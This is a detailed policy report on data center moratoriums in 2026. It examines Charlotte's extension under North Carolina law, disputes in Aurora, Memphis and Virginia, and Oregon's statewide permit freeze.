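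For a pause of 60 days or less, a council has to publish notice at least seven days before the hearing. Durham's pause in May lasted exactly 60 days. A longer pause has to follow the ordinary procedure for a zoning change, which requires two published notices, according to *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a guide from the University of North Carolina School of Government. A council can skip the notice and hearing only if there is an "imminent and substantial threat" to public health or safety.

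The ordinance then has to contain four statements. The table shows what Charlotte's staff drafted for each.

| What the ordinance must state | Charlotte's draft in June |
|---|---|
| The problem, and why alternatives to a pause would not solve it | Concerns about the environment, energy and water; larger data centers; limited legal authority since 2024 |
| Which approvals stop, and how that helps | All steps on applications for new data centers, to give the city time for research |
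| An end date, and why the pause needs to last that long | November 5, or sooner if the city adopts standards; time for research and public comment |
| What the government will do during the pause, and when | Research by a consultant, policy work by a staff team, public engagement, then proposed changes |

The statute sets no maximum length. A pause has to be "reasonable" and can't last longer than the government needs to deal with the problem. The government also can't impose a pause in order to write new rules on housing.

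The law exempts projects that are far enough along, including those with a building permit, an approved site-specific vesting plan, or heavy spending in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval. It also exempts projects whose special use permit applications the government has accepted as complete. Other developers who filed complete applications before the pause can choose the old rules once processing resumes, but the statute doesn't expressly allow them to proceed in the meantime. Charlotte's exemption for complete applications was therefore broader than the law required.

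The city's plans had been public for four weeks when the pause began. Advance notice like this gave developers in Florida time to file, but Charlotte was less exposed to a rush because a full set of construction plans for a large data center takes months to prepare.

### How 150 days became 497

The city divided the original pause into two 75-day halves. Staff would study data centers and other cities' rules until August 22, then propose any changes to the city code and take them through a hearing and a council vote by November 5.

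Staff raised a possible extension with the council on September 14, according to the City of Charlotte's timeline. That was 98 days into the pause and only three weeks into the half reserved for writing rules. They could not have waited much longer, because an extension requires the same notice and hearing as a long pause. The council scheduled the hearing on September 28, held it on October 12 and voted on October 26, ten days before the pause would have expired.

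A 150-day pause therefore gave the city about 14 weeks to work before it had to start arranging an extension. New zoning rules would have needed their own notice and hearing in the same period, and nobody could draft them until the research was done.

The research came from the World Resources Institute, an environmental nonprofit. Its report describes the known effects of data centers, including some specific to Charlotte, and what other local governments have done, but it doesn't directly recommend changes to the city's rules. WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026) reported that the city said in late September it needed more time to review the research. Staff also still had to do technical research on possible rules, such as cooling standards and a requirement to verify capacity.

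The task force was also still working. Its members were chosen for their knowledge of development, infrastructure, the environment or the neighborhoods where Charlotte is growing, and the city planned seven meetings. During the extension, the members will meet policy experts and agree on recommendations, while the city hires a consultant to draft detailed requirements.

The council unanimously approved the extension. District 6 representative Kimberly Owens said the council had no other option, according to *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (Turner, 2026).

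### Whether Charlotte met the test for an extension

A North Carolina government can extend a pause only if it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" that it promised in the original ordinance, and only if "new facts and conditions" justify more time. The extension must also repeat the four statements and identify the new facts and conditions.

Charlotte probably meets the first requirement. It published the outside research, set up the staff team and hosted six engagement sessions. It did not deliver the consultant's recommendations it had promised in its June plan, or the draft rules it was supposed to produce in the second half of the pause. But the city had promised only "necessary" changes to its code. The statute requires only feasible steps, and proposing and adopting complex rules in 75 days was not very realistic.

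The requirement for new facts is harder to meet. In June the city already knew about data centers' demand for water and power, their growing size and the limits on its own authority. The best candidate is the World Resources Institute's findings, which the city received during the pause. The lack of a new state law is weaker, since staff had told the council on June 1 that it was unclear whether the legislature would act. A strict judge could also say that unfinished work is not a new fact, because otherwise any slow city could extend its pause.

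The extension is defensible, but a developer would have an argument against it. The statute makes a lawsuit against a pause more useful than it would be in California, where a case can easily outlast the pause. North Carolina courts have to give these cases priority, and the local government has to prove that it followed the required procedure. In April 2026, Eco Tip West sued Chatham County, claiming that the county's one-year pause was unlawful and that the company's data center was exempt.

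Charlotte's pause has given few companies a strong reason to sue. American Tower needs a rezoning, which the council could refuse even without a pause. A company that owns land where the code already allows data centers would have more to gain by suing.

### The 2024 limit on downzoning

Downzoning is a zoning change that reduces what an owner may build or do on a property. Before December 2024, North Carolina required the owner's consent only when a third party, such as a neighbor, asked for the change. A city or county could downzone land on its own initiative without the owner's consent.

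The legislature removed that exception in a disaster relief bill, Senate Bill 382. The governor vetoed it on November 26, 2024, and lawmakers overrode the veto on December 11, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *S382* (2024). The limit also voided downzonings that local governments had adopted in the 180 days before it took effect.

The law now requires written consent from every affected owner if a zoning change does any of three things:

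- reduces how densely an owner can develop the land
- reduces the uses that the zoning allows there
- makes an existing use, building, lot or site feature on nonresidential land nonconforming, meaning that it no longer meets the code

On October 26, council member LaWana Mayfield asked how far data centers would have to be from homes. The 2024 law makes that sort of rule difficult. If Charlotte required data centers in its industrial districts to be at least 500 feet from homes, for example, owners of closer lots would lose a use they have now, and any existing data center within 500 feet would become nonconforming. The city would need consent from all of those owners, so a single refusal could block the rule.

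According to *Twilight Zone?* (2026), a *Wake Forest Law Review* article, a North Carolina city can't bar new data centers from a district that allows them while exempting existing ones unless all the affected owners agree in writing. Loudoun County stopped allowing data centers by right, which would be risky in North Carolina for the same reason. Lovelady (2024), in *Limits on "Down-Zoning"*, considers it unclear whether requiring a special use permit for a use previously allowed without one counts as downzoning.

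Charlotte may be in a worse position than its neighbors. Of the 13 local governments on its list, it was the only one whose code defined data centers before its pause. Where a code never mentioned them, a county can argue that it is regulating a new use and taking nothing away. (Lovelady expects many rules on new uses to count as downzoning anyway.)

A moratorium largely avoids the problem because it falls under its own statute and doesn't change the zoning. But when the pause ends, owners can again use whatever rights the zoning gives them, so a city that can't change those rights has a reason to keep extending the pause.

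Charlotte still has some options without a new state law. Lovelady thinks the 2024 limit probably applies only to zoning ordinances, which would let the city restrict noise and set conditions for connecting to its water system. Standards that apply only to new construction might also be allowed, though Lovelady warns that they could break the law.

The council also has more control over large projects than it might seem from the debate. Both exempt campuses needed conditional rezonings, in which the owner agrees to site-specific conditions, and the council approved them in 2023 and 2025. It could have refused either one or asked for stricter conditions. If most sites big enough for a hyperscale campus also need a rezoning, the 2024 law mainly protects smaller data centers on land already zoned for them.

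### What the council wants from the legislature

On October 26, council members said they were waiting for the state to decide whether to change local governments' power over data centers, whether to regulate data centers itself, and whether to pause them statewide for two years (WSOC-TV, *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments*, 2026). Council member JD Mazuera Arias hoped to see "some of our authorities be reinstated to us."

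Two bills would do that. House Bill 24 would repeal the 2024 change, according to the UNC School of Government. Senate Bill 587 would again let a local government downzone land on its own initiative and drop the provision on nonconforming property.

The council was also watching Senate Bill 730, which would not restore the city's zoning power. The House passed it 69–44 in June, with two Democrats joining the Republican majority, Skibell (2026) reported in *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House*. The House version, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), would set state rules for data centers of 100 MW or more. Developers would have to study the noise at homes and schools within 500 feet, and the state would bar cooling systems that rely mainly on evaporation.

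The bill leaves local zoning authority unchanged, so the limit on downzoning would remain. The ban on evaporative cooling would exempt projects that already have local approval, which should include both of Charlotte's large campuses.

The statewide pause that council members mentioned is probably House Bill 1189, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026). It would stop state agencies and local governments from issuing siting permits for data centers of 100 MW or more between August 1, 2026, and August 1, 2028. It would also give a UNC research program $200,000 to study data centers' effects on the power grid, electric rates, water, air, noise and property values. In mid-October, four advocacy groups, including Yadkin Riverkeeper and the Carolina Federation, called for a two-year statewide pause on hyperscale data centers (Moody, 2026, *Environmental, political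 advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*).

A statewide pause could stop projects that Charlotte's does not. House Bill 1189 has no exemption for projects approved earlier, so it might delay the city's two large campuses if they still needed siting permits. Their owners would probably argue that they had vested rights. The bill would not affect American Tower's 3 MW project, which only the city's pause covers.

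The bill looked unlikely to pass. The House referred it to the Rules Committee on May 5, the last action listed in the UNC School of Government's summary, *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026). When Charlotte's council voted in October, members were still waiting to see whether the legislature would approve a statewide pause, although this bill's start date had passed almost three months earlier. Supporters of any bill that hasn't passed when a new legislature convenes in January 2027 will have to introduce it again.

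The new end date gives Charlotte most of 2027 to see what the next legislature does, but the study that House Bill 1189 would require wouldn't be due until December 1, 2027, six weeks after the city's pause is set to end. If the legislature does nothing, the council will have to let data center applications resume under much the same zoning or extend the pause again. North Carolina doesn't limit the number of extensions, but each one needs new facts, and another year of waiting for the state would be a weak justification.

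### The unions' objection

Turner (2026) reported in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that residents at the October 12 hearing asked the council to extend the pause, while workers asked the council to lift it. Council members said labor unions had told them the pause was keeping union members from getting new work.

The objection is reasonable, but the pause has probably reduced construction work only slightly so far. The exempt projects, which total 712 to 912 MW, can keep hiring. The jobs at risk are on projects that developers would have proposed after June 8, and those would have needed time for design and approval before construction crews started. The loss could therefore come in 2027 or 2028, as the exempt campuses near completion. Each extension increases the loss by lengthening the gap between projects.

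Several council members agreed with the unions about the benefits. Danté Anderson called data centers an "economic opportunity," and others said they wanted Charlotte to have the jobs. But they said the city first needed clear rules to protect its water, air and infrastructure. That is a good reason to wait if the city finishes the rules by October 2027. If the city is mainly waiting for the legislature, the council is asking construction workers to give up future projects without knowing whether the city will ever be able to adopt the rules.

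### Raleigh's six-month pause

Raleigh started its pause four months after Charlotte. The neighboring town of Cary had unanimously adopted an 18-month pause on August 27, according to ABC11's *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development* (2026). On September 15, Raleigh's council told its attorney to draft a six-month pause on approvals for major data centers, according to the City of Raleigh's *City Council to Hold Public Hearing on Temporary Moratorium* (2026).

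Community groups in Raleigh wanted a 32-month pause, Rivadeneira (2026) reported in *Concejo Municipal de Raleigh frena por seis meses un proyecto*. A pause that long would have matched the one at Lake Tahoe in *Tahoe-Sierra*, and it would have been hard to justify under a statute that allows only as much time as the work requires. According to DoRaleigh's *Raleigh City Council Recap October 6, 2026* (2026), the council approved a six-month pause on October 6, and any new rules will go through the normal process for amending the city's development code.

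Raleigh's six-month pause is only about a month longer than Charlotte's original one, and Raleigh faces the same limit on downzoning. Its pause is narrower, covering only major data centers, and it can use Charlotte's research. But Raleigh will probably have to consider an extension by February 2027 unless it settles for rules that don't take away any owner's existing rights.

### Texas's 90-day limit and Fort Worth's plan

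In Texas, a city's pause on commercial development expires after 90 days unless the city extends it, and it can last no more than 180 days in total. Separate rules apply if the city is short of public facilities such as water or sewer lines. Charlotte's original 150-day pause would have needed an extension in Texas, and the extended pause of 497 days would be illegal.

Fort Worth has planned its pause around this limit. In July 2026, a majority of its council members called for a temporary halt, two days after the city's zoning commission considered draft rules for data centers (Lenzen and Lopez, 2026, *Majority of Fort Worth council members call for data center moratorium*). On August 11, the council voted unanimously to take the first steps toward a 90-day halt starting in February 2027 (Lopez, 2026, *Data center moratorium takes first steps*). It also voted that day on an advisory committee.

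The halt still needs the council's final approval. *Fort Worth leaders receive data center recommendations that could lead to moratorium* (Castillo and Freemon, 2026) reports that city leaders received the recommendations on November 10, when a pause was only a possibility.

Charlotte paused applications before beginning its research, while Fort Worth is doing much of its research first and plans to pause applications only for the last few months, when the council would be ready to adopt rules. That makes a 90-day pause more realistic and blocks applications for a much shorter time. The drawback is that developers have from August until February to file, compared with four weeks in Charlotte.

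Denton, north of Fort Worth, has already used the Texas procedure. The Dallas Focal's *Denton Joins Growing North Texas Pushback with 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported on December 2 that Denton's council voted unanimously for a 90-day pause.

| City or town | Length of pause | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 150 days, extended by 347 | October 18, 2027, at the latest |
| Raleigh | Six months, major data centers only | April 2027 |
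| Cary | 18 months | February 2028 |
| Fort Worth | 90 days, not yet approved | May 2027, or August if extended to the limit |
| Denton | 90 days | Around the start of March 2027 |

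## Disputed pauses in Aurora, Memphis and Virginia

On October 26, 2026, the city council of Aurora, Colorado, rejected a data center moratorium, the same day Charlotte's council unanimously extended its own. Residents called out "shame," Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*. The Aurora council passed a moratorium four weeks later. By then, the developer those residents were fighting had given up its site.

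In Memphis, the dispute was mainly over how long the pause should last. A long pause failed on a tie vote, and the city then passed a short one. In Virginia, a county must first determine whether it may pause data centers at all.

### Aurora's two proposals in August

Aurora is a city of about 400,000 just east of Denver. In the summer of 2026 it had nine data centers and five more in development. Denver had already imposed a one-year pause and neighboring Jefferson County a 10-month one, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026). Council member Amy Wiles, who represents a fast-growing eastern district that she considers ripe for data centers, wanted Aurora to stop taking applications too.

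The council considered two resolutions in August. Wiles's resolution would have paused new applications indefinitely while the city wrote rules on where data centers could go, how far they had to be from homes and when they needed a special permit. Curtis Gardner's, which had no pause, gave the city manager 35 days to recommend rules, including a ban on evaporative cooling and required setbacks and landscaping in certain areas.

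Sentinel Colorado reported that the ten council members split evenly on Wiles's resolution and Mayor Mike Coffman broke the tie against it. Gardner's resolution then passed 7–4. Denver7 described the rejected pause as lasting six months, but the six-month pause was probably a separate proposal, which the council had removed from the agenda at the start of the meeting.

Coffman said he chose Gardner's version for its short timetable. Other opponents of the pause raised concerns about money and driving businesses away. City Manager Jason Batchelor said data centers had generated more than $24 million in revenue for the city. That appears to be a cumulative total, so the yearly amount would be smaller. Wiles answered that she only wanted to "get things right before we get too far down the road."

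Many residents who spoke were worried about water and electricity, but the council had little left to decide about either. The general manager of the city's water utility said the nine existing data centers use 0.3% of Aurora's water supply. Five more like them would bring that to about 0.5%, though new data centers tend to be larger. The general manager also said the city's standards already effectively prohibited designs that rely heavily on evaporative cooling, so Gardner's ban would have changed little. The state's Public Utilities Commission and Xcel Energy, the local power company, handle electricity.

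The remaining issue was location. Aurora's code allowed data centers in industrial, airport and mixed office-industrial districts. It also allowed them in some other mixed-use districts as a conditional use, which requires public hearings and a final decision by the council. Wiles saw no need to put data centers near homes when the city had plenty of industrial and warehouse land. She doubted the new rules would keep them away from homes and predicted the rules would "favor large business over community concerns," according to Kiowa County Press' *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*. The rules would exempt data centers already in the development process.

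### Why the Trident project was hard to stop

The dispute over location soon involved a specific project called Trident, a data center that Vantage Data Centers wanted to build in the Windler development in northeast Aurora. Vantage builds large data centers and leases them to other companies. The site plan showed two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on 108 acres, according to Baxtel's *Vantage*, an industry directory entry. The city was still reviewing the plan in October.

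Neighbors objected mainly that the site was too close to their homes, and they formed a nonprofit, Join Unite, to oppose it. At a September 28 council meeting, one speaker reminded members that they too would retire someday and added, "I certainly hope you're not betrayed by developers and government officials" (Harford, 2026, *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*).

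A week later, Coffman changed his position. He now wanted to stop Trident "regardless of the litigation risk," Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*.

That risk was real because Colorado law generally requires a city to judge a site plan by the rules in force when the developer submitted it. A city can apply a newer rule to a pending application only when it needs the rule for the immediate preservation of public health and safety. An ordinary pause on new applications would therefore not have applied to Trident. To include Trident, the city would have had to prove that an unbuilt project posed an urgent danger.

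Coffman called a special meeting on a moratorium in mid-October, then canceled it on October 19, saying that without certain members' votes, "the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely" (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*).

This is surprising, because he had changed his mind since August and could have broken the tie the other way if the other ten members had voted as they did then. Either someone who had supported Wiles's pause was absent or unwilling to back this one, or the measure needed more than a simple majority, as local laws that take effect immediately often do.

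### What Vantage offered

On October 22, four days before the council's vote, news came that Vantage was looking for another site. Vantage asked the city to hold off on both the moratorium and the new rules while it looked, according to *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (Harford, 2026).

There was also a practical reason for this, though residents could easily see it as a delaying tactic. Trident's existing application had some protection from new rules, while an application for a different site would have none. If the council had paused all new applications that week and exempted pending ones, Vantage could have kept pursuing the site its neighbors hated but could not have applied for a better one in Aurora.

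The offer was also weak because Vantage had not committed to leaving. On November 6, its spokesman, Mark Freeman, still said that "no decision has been made to relocate the project" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*). A council that waited might have ended up with no pause, no new rules and Trident on its original site. One opponent of the request rejected any delay and wanted rules to ensure that the city would "never have another Trident situation again."

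The council turned down the moratorium on October 26 anyway. Gary Zimmerman, a resident, said, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," to cheers from his neighbors.

Another attempt failed on November 9, but a ban on tax incentives for data centers advanced that night (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). Alison Coombs, who had opposed Gardner's resolution in August because it didn't go as far as Wiles's, pointed out that the council already votes on every sales and use tax incentive. Her point is a good one. The ban would discourage developers from asking for incentives, but a later council that wanted to grant one could repeal it.

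By November 18, the agenda included both a new moratorium and a rule about relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). It made sense to pair them because Vantage could move within Aurora only if the city still allowed it to apply.

The council passed the moratorium on November 23, and it runs through September 2027, Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*. Coffman told residents he was "grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed." Vantage had abandoned the site over concerns about the nearby neighborhoods. Focal News' *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026), an unsigned article that credits the news to the television station 9News, said it was still unclear what Vantage would do with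 the land or whether another developer would step in.

Vantage was leaving, so the council could adopt a pause with much less risk of a lawsuit over Trident than in October. The new pause also had an end date, about ten months away, unlike the indefinite ones that Wiles proposed in August and Coffman in mid-October. Vantage's departure was probably the more important change, because it came within days of the vote, but either change could have won over a hesitant member.

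Vantage gave up the site while the council was still refusing to pass a moratorium, so the moratorium did not drive the company away. Vantage apparently left because of months of opposition, a mayor willing to risk a lawsuit and the likelihood of stricter rules.

### Microsoft's application in the same part of Aurora

Join Unite's members then learned that Microsoft had applied to build a data center near 56th Avenue and E-470, in the same part of the city. It would cover about 385,000 square feet, a little less than half the size of Trident. Focal News' *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026) reported that the city's review cycle officially began on November 23, hours before the council voted.

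The timing was less close than the headline suggests. According to the same article, Microsoft, which already owned the land, submitted its original application in October and revised it on November 20. Under Colorado's rule, the October date should count, so holding the vote a day earlier would probably not have stopped the project.

An earlier pause might have blocked Microsoft's October application. The application would have come too late if Wiles's resolution had passed in August and the city had put it into effect promptly, or if the city had adopted a pause at the beginning of October. The months the council spent arguing about Trident therefore gave Microsoft time to apply. Few people could see this at the time because the public was watching a different developer.

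As with the Kanner Highway project in Florida, the timing doesn't show whether Microsoft hurried to file before a pause. Harford (2026) reported in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* that the project was moving forward by December 1 despite the moratorium.

Aurora can still require the project to meet the standards that applied in October. But if the land is in a district that allows data centers outright, the council may have no vote on whether to approve the project.

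### Memphis and the 135-day compromise

In Memphis, the dispute disrupted a council meeting in early October. When the council voted on October 20, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie and a 135-day pause passed 7–5. Some reports describe the failed version as lasting one year.

Memphis's 135-day pause, counted from the vote, ends on March 4, 2027. It is 15 days shorter than Charlotte's original pause, which proved too short, so opponents of a long pause in Memphis may have mostly delayed the argument. But a short deadline forces the city to show some progress before it asks for more time, which may be what the deciding member wanted.

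Much of the distrust stems from Elon Musk's data centers. In June 2024, his AI company, xAI, announced that it would turn a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis into a data center called Colossus. Council members complained that they had not heard about it in advance. xAI says it built the first phase in 122 days, and the council's pause is less than two weeks longer than that.

xAI could move so fast partly because it used an existing industrial building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full connection to the grid. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines at the site in aerial images. The company did not yet have an air permit for them. It argued that they were temporary and did not need one. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines that July. Residents of nearby Boxtown, a historically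 Black neighborhood already surrounded by industry, had objected to the exhaust for months.

In 2025, xAI bought a warehouse in the Whitehaven area of Memphis for a second data center and set up turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power it. Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

A pause on new city approvals would do little about these problems, because it does not shut down a data center that is already running. The county health department, not the council, issues air permits for turbines in Memphis, and Mississippi regulates the ones in Southaven. The pause could still delay new buildings, including another company's, and give the city time to decide whether a developer should be able to convert an old factory without a public vote.

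Memphis has an advantage over Aurora and San Diego because it owns Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which supplies its electricity and water. The city council approves the utility's budget and rates, so it can influence what large customers pay and what they must build before they connect. Those terms can outlast a 135-day pause. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the utility, must also approve very large loads.

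Tennessee law also makes a pause more effective against pending projects than Colorado law does. A developer in Tennessee generally gains a vested right when the local government approves a development plan or issues a building permit. A project with only a pending application is usually still subject to new rules, so a Memphis pause could in principle stop an application like Microsoft's in Aurora.

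### Why a Virginia county probably can't pause data centers

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, but its counties have some of the weakest authority to pause them. The state's courts apply a strict version of Dillon's Rule, the limit on local powers that the Iowa judge John F. Dillon set out in 1868. They rule against a county if there is reasonable doubt that the legislature granted it the power it claims.

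No Virginia statute expressly lets a county stop accepting data center applications while it writes new rules, so the county would have to argue that its zoning power includes the power to pause applications. The Virginia Supreme Court rejected much the same argument from Fairfax County in *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975). State law specified how localities were to process site plans and subdivision plats, and the court would not infer a power to suspend that process.

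The court in *Horne* objected to the lack of authority for the pause. A county that tried to distinguish the case by pausing only one land use would still lack that authority.

What a county can do depends on which approvals the project needs:

| Project in Virginia | What the county can do without a pause |
|---|---|
| Needs a rezoning | Refuse it, or take up to 12 months to decide |
| Needs a special exception or special use permit | Refuse it or attach conditions |
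| Allowed by right, no site plan approved | Change the zoning first, with notice and hearings |
| Allowed by right, site plan approved | Very little, if the owner has spent heavily in reliance on the approval |

State law gives a Virginia county's board up to 12 months to decide on a rezoning, so the county can already delay projects that need one for about a year. The owner can't force an earlier decision just by asking for one. The board can't delay by-right projects this way because they need no rezoning, which is why Loudoun County removed data centers from its by-right uses in March 2025. Henrico County, next to Richmond, began requiring a special permit for data centers a few months later.

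Those changes take time, and developers can file plans while the county holds hearings. In Virginia, filing alone doesn't usually create a vested right. The owner must first obtain a significant government act, such as an approved site plan, and then spend substantial money or take on extensive obligations in good faith. But if the county must process a by-right plan under the old rules and the plan meets them, the developer can get that approval before the new rules pass.

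This is almost the reverse of the position in Charlotte, which can pause data centers but may be unable to remove a by-right use. Most California councils have both powers, so they can pause applications while they change the zoning.

### How opponents stopped Virginia's largest project without a pause

Without a moratorium, residents of Prince William County, southwest of Washington, defeated a much bigger project than Trident. The developers QTS and Compass Datacenters wanted to build 37 data centers on 2,100 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. The effort began in July 2021, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026).

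The county board approved the rezonings 4–3, with one abstention, in December 2023 after a hearing of more than 24 hours. The vote came in the last weeks of the board's term, after its chair, who supported the project, had lost a primary to a candidate who opposed it.

Residents then sued, and courts voided the approvals because of mistakes in the newspaper notices that Virginia requires a county to publish before a rezoning hearing. Bloomberg's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) reported in May that Compass had abandoned its campus of more than 800 acres, while QTS was still fighting in court for a similar-sized one next to it. By early July, QTS had pulled out too.

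The court voided the rezonings over faulty newspaper notices, but that does not fully explain why the project failed. A county can normally fix faulty notice by advertising and voting again. Years of opposition had made that very hard here, and the developers would have had to win the second vote from a board whose new chair had campaigned against the project.

The case is encouraging for opponents in other Virginia counties, but they cannot count on the same result. It took years of litigation and succeeded only because the county had made a mistake. A board that follows the notice rules can approve a large project by a one-vote margin, and courts will usually defer to it.

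### The proposal for a three-year statewide pause

In October 2026, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide pause on data centers, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported on October 15. A state law would avoid the Dillon's Rule problem because the rule doesn't bind the legislature.

The proposal would be difficult to put into effect quickly. Virginia's next regular session begins in January 2027, and a bill passed then would normally take effect on July 1. An emergency law could take effect sooner, but it would need the support of four-fifths of the members voting in each chamber. Unless the bill set an earlier cutoff, developers would have more than eight months after the proposal was first reported to win local approvals.

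A three-year pause would also affect some local budgets much more than others. In 2024, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which studies policy for Virginia's legislature, found that data centers supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data center markets. Existing data centers would still bring in taxes during a pause, but a county that had counted on revenue from new ones would have to cut planned spending or raise other taxes.

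A more modest bill could authorize counties to pause data centers for a limited time, with a hearing and a work plan, as North Carolina does. Counties that want the revenue could keep taking applications, while those without rules could pause long enough to write them. The bill would do less about regional power prices, since a data center in one county affects customers in others, but it is more likely to attract support from legislators whose areas depend on the industry.

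### The arguments that decide close votes

The tax argument against a pause works best before a controversial project reaches the council. It helped defeat the August pause in Aurora, where the revenue came from data centers that most residents had never noticed. Council members who cite past revenue as the cost of a pause are mistaken, because existing data centers keep paying taxes during one. A pause delays revenue from future data centers, and a ten-month pause delays it by about ten months unless the developer goes elsewhere.

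Before the pause, the Memphis council set aside a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI for neighborhoods within five miles of the data center. The whole city usually shares the tax revenue from a data center, while a few neighborhoods get the noise and exhaust, which weakens the usual argument that the revenue justifies the project. The set-aside addresses that weakness, but it does less for residents who mainly object to breathing the exhaust.

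Coffman's remark about litigation shows that Aurora expected a legal fight with Vantage if it stopped Trident, so a cautious council member had good reason to vote against a pause while that application was pending. Once Vantage withdrew, the same member could support a pause at little risk. In Virginia, the legal objection usually ends the discussion because a county that adopts a pause without authority could lose in court and have to process the applications anyway.

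Construction jobs are a stronger argument against a long pause than a short one. The Virginia commission found that about 1,500 people may work on a typical large data center site at the height of construction. A long or open-ended pause can therefore take a lot of work away from construction workers, while a 135-day pause mostly delays the start of projects that would have needed months of design and review anyway. This may be one reason a pause with an end date is easier to pass.

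Loss of trust in the developer seems to have changed the most minds in Aurora, though it is harder to measure. Coffman voted against a pause in August, when the debate was about data centers in general, but tried to stop Trident in October, when residents were accusing the city and a particular developer of betraying them. Vantage made its position worse by asking for a delay without committing to leave. In Memphis, xAI built first and dealt with the turbine permits later, which gave council members a reason to want rules in place before the next project.

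In Aurora, Dan Bergander of Join Unite wants a plain-language summary of Microsoft's site plan and asks whether the building is "just the first building of five." Microsoft did not respond to Focal News before the article ran. If it plans only one building, it could easily say so publicly. Another member, Tara Miller, no longer looks to the council for an answer. She wants the state to regulate data centers because she says fighting them "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" is not working.

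## Oregon's state pause and Umatilla's emergency

On October 20, 2026, the city council of Umatilla, Oregon, declared a state of emergency over data centers because it wanted Governor Tina Kotek to lift a statewide pause on them. Kotek had created the pause eleven days earlier by telling environmental regulators to stop issuing permits. Umatilla had no pause or ban of its own.

A statewide pause spares residents from fighting data centers one city at a time, as Miller complained of having to do in Aurora, but it also applies in places that want them. Morrow and Umatilla counties, on the Columbia River in northeastern Oregon, have more than 50 data centers, and Amazon owns most of the largest sites. Local officials there did not expect Kotek's first call for a moratorium to slow the expansion, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion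 in Eastern Oregon* (2026).

### The halt on state land

Kotek began by stopping the sale of about 32 acres of state-owned land in Salem, the state capital, for a proposed data center. Then, on September 8, she told every state agency to pause requests to buy, lease or cross state property for data centers, according to *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office. The pause lasts through July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the legislature replaces it sooner.

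The pause stopped few data centers, if any. Kotek's office said no state agency was considering a data center on state property, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). But the pause also covers rights-of-way, which is probably why it affected other projects. OPB's *Fiber, broadband projects by Oregon highways on hold* (2026) reported that the state transportation department was checking at least 20 permits to see how much the projects would support data centers. A single fiber line can serve both a data center and the towns around it, so some of those permits will be hard to classify.

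On the day of the September order, demonstrators at the Capitol demanded much more than the order provided. Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit based in La Grande, in eastern Oregon, organized the rally with Food & Water Watch, Columbia Riverkeeper and others, and called for a three-year pause. News From The States reported that the crowd shouted for Kotek to declare a state of emergency to stop data center development. Kotek spoke against data centers at the rally, but her office said in its announcement that the state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium."

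### The October letter to environmental regulators

On October 9, Kotek wrote to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), and told the agency not to issue any air or water pollution permits for building or expanding data centers until July 2027, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Kotek also told DEQ to stop processing applications from cities and counties that wanted to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers.

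Kotek did not announce the letter. Oregon Rural Action obtained it and shared it on October 13, the day of the last debate in the governor's race. Kotek's Republican opponent, state senator Christine Drazan, had repeatedly attacked her for supporting tax breaks for data centers. Both candidates had endorsed a moratorium, so officials who wanted the permits back had little reason to hope the election would help them.

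In the letter, Kotek said the pause would give her time to consider recommendations from her data center advisory committee and give the legislature time to act. In September, after nine months and seven meetings, the committee issued a 20-page report of preliminary findings and questions instead of the cost-benefit analysis it had been asked to produce. Its final recommendations were due by the end of the year, shortly before the legislature convened in January 2027.

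The July date fits the legislature's calendar because Oregon's constitution limits regular sessions in odd-numbered years to 160 days unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to extend them. But new Oregon laws normally take effect on the following January 1. Unless legislators set an earlier date, the pause would end six months before any new rules began, and Kotek would face pressure to extend it.

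### How a permit freeze works as a moratorium

A 400 MW data center would have about 200 diesel backup generators at the ratio proposed for the Massena project in New York. Together, the generators can emit enough pollution that the developer needs a state air permit before installing them. A developer who can't get the permit could switch to batteries or accept the risk of outages, but either would be expensive or unattractive for a very large site.

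The water permits are a second obstacle. Evaporative cooling leaves water with concentrated minerals, which the operator has to discharge under its own permit or send to a public treatment system that also has a permit. Kotek's letter covers both options. Wastewater is a sensitive subject around Umatilla, where the groundwater has had high nitrate levels, mainly from farming, since long before the data centers arrived.

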